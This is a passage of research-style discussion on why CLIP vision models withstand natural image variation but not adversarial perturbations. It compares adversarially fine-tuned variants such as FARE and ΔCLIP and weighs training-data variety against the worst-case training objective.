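A simple explanation that would fit all these results is that models become robust to the kinds of variation in their training images. CLIP copes with sketches and odd photographs because its web images vary in style and subject. Those images contain no worst-case perturbations, so CLIP has no resistance to such perturbations until adversarial training adds them.

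The claim about variety is the best supported, because CLIP loses most of its advantage on drawings when its training data contain none. But a large dataset doesn't guarantee the effect, and architecture also matters.

We can safely assume that web images don't contain worst-case perturbations for CLIP, although nobody can check this directly because the perturbations depend on CLIP's weights, which did not exist when people took the photographs. Web images do contain noise and compression, but these changes are nearly random with respect to the model. In the linear example, even the worst of a million random patterns did far less damage than a computed one. Collecting more photographs would not realistically supply the missing perturbations.

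FARE is the clearest evidence that adversarial training supplies what CLIP's original training lacks. It added only perturbations of ImageNet images, with no new photographs, captions or labels, and accuracy on attacked ImageNet-R images rose from 0% to about 40%. Adversarial training changes the training objective, from average loss to worst-case loss, at least as much as it changes the data. The perturbed images are computed from the model and change whenever its weights do. If a developer computed them once and trained on the fixed set, an attacker could compute new ones for the finished model. The data can still carry some of the effect, since Ilyas and colleagues obtained partly robust classifiers by ordinary training on images rebuilt from a robust model's features.

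If more varied training images improve adversarial robustness as they do natural robustness, perturbing a wider range of images should make models resist attacks on a wider range of images. ΔCLIP's results fit this prediction, with 88.0% accuracy on attacked pictures of car models against FARE's 12.7%. But ΔCLIP also had a larger encoder and trained on more than 2,000 times as many samples, so variety may not explain the gap. FARE's results on drawings are evidence against a close parallel, because training on perturbed photographs protected sketches about as well as photographs, whereas CLIP needs to see drawings before it can recognise them well. A more direct test of variety would compare fine-tuning the same encoder on perturbed ImageNet images with fine-tuning it on an equal number of perturbed web images, which AdvFLYP's use of web images makes possible.

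The argument also doesn't explain why networks are vulnerable to begin with. Gradient steps can fool even some networks with random weights, which have learned nothing from images. Training left CLIP vulnerable because its data lacked perturbed images, and the non-robust features CLIP learned probably added to the vulnerability.

The argument also does not predict that adversarial training will change natural robustness. Yet every adversarially fine-tuned CLIP model in these tests lost accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and models trained with larger perturbation budgets lost more. More varied training images can raise natural robustness while adversarial accuracy stays at zero, but adversarial training has changed both. ΔCLIP's scores suggest that web-scale data prevents much of the loss in natural robustness. Comparing ΔCLIP with a version trained without perturbations would show how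 much loss remains.
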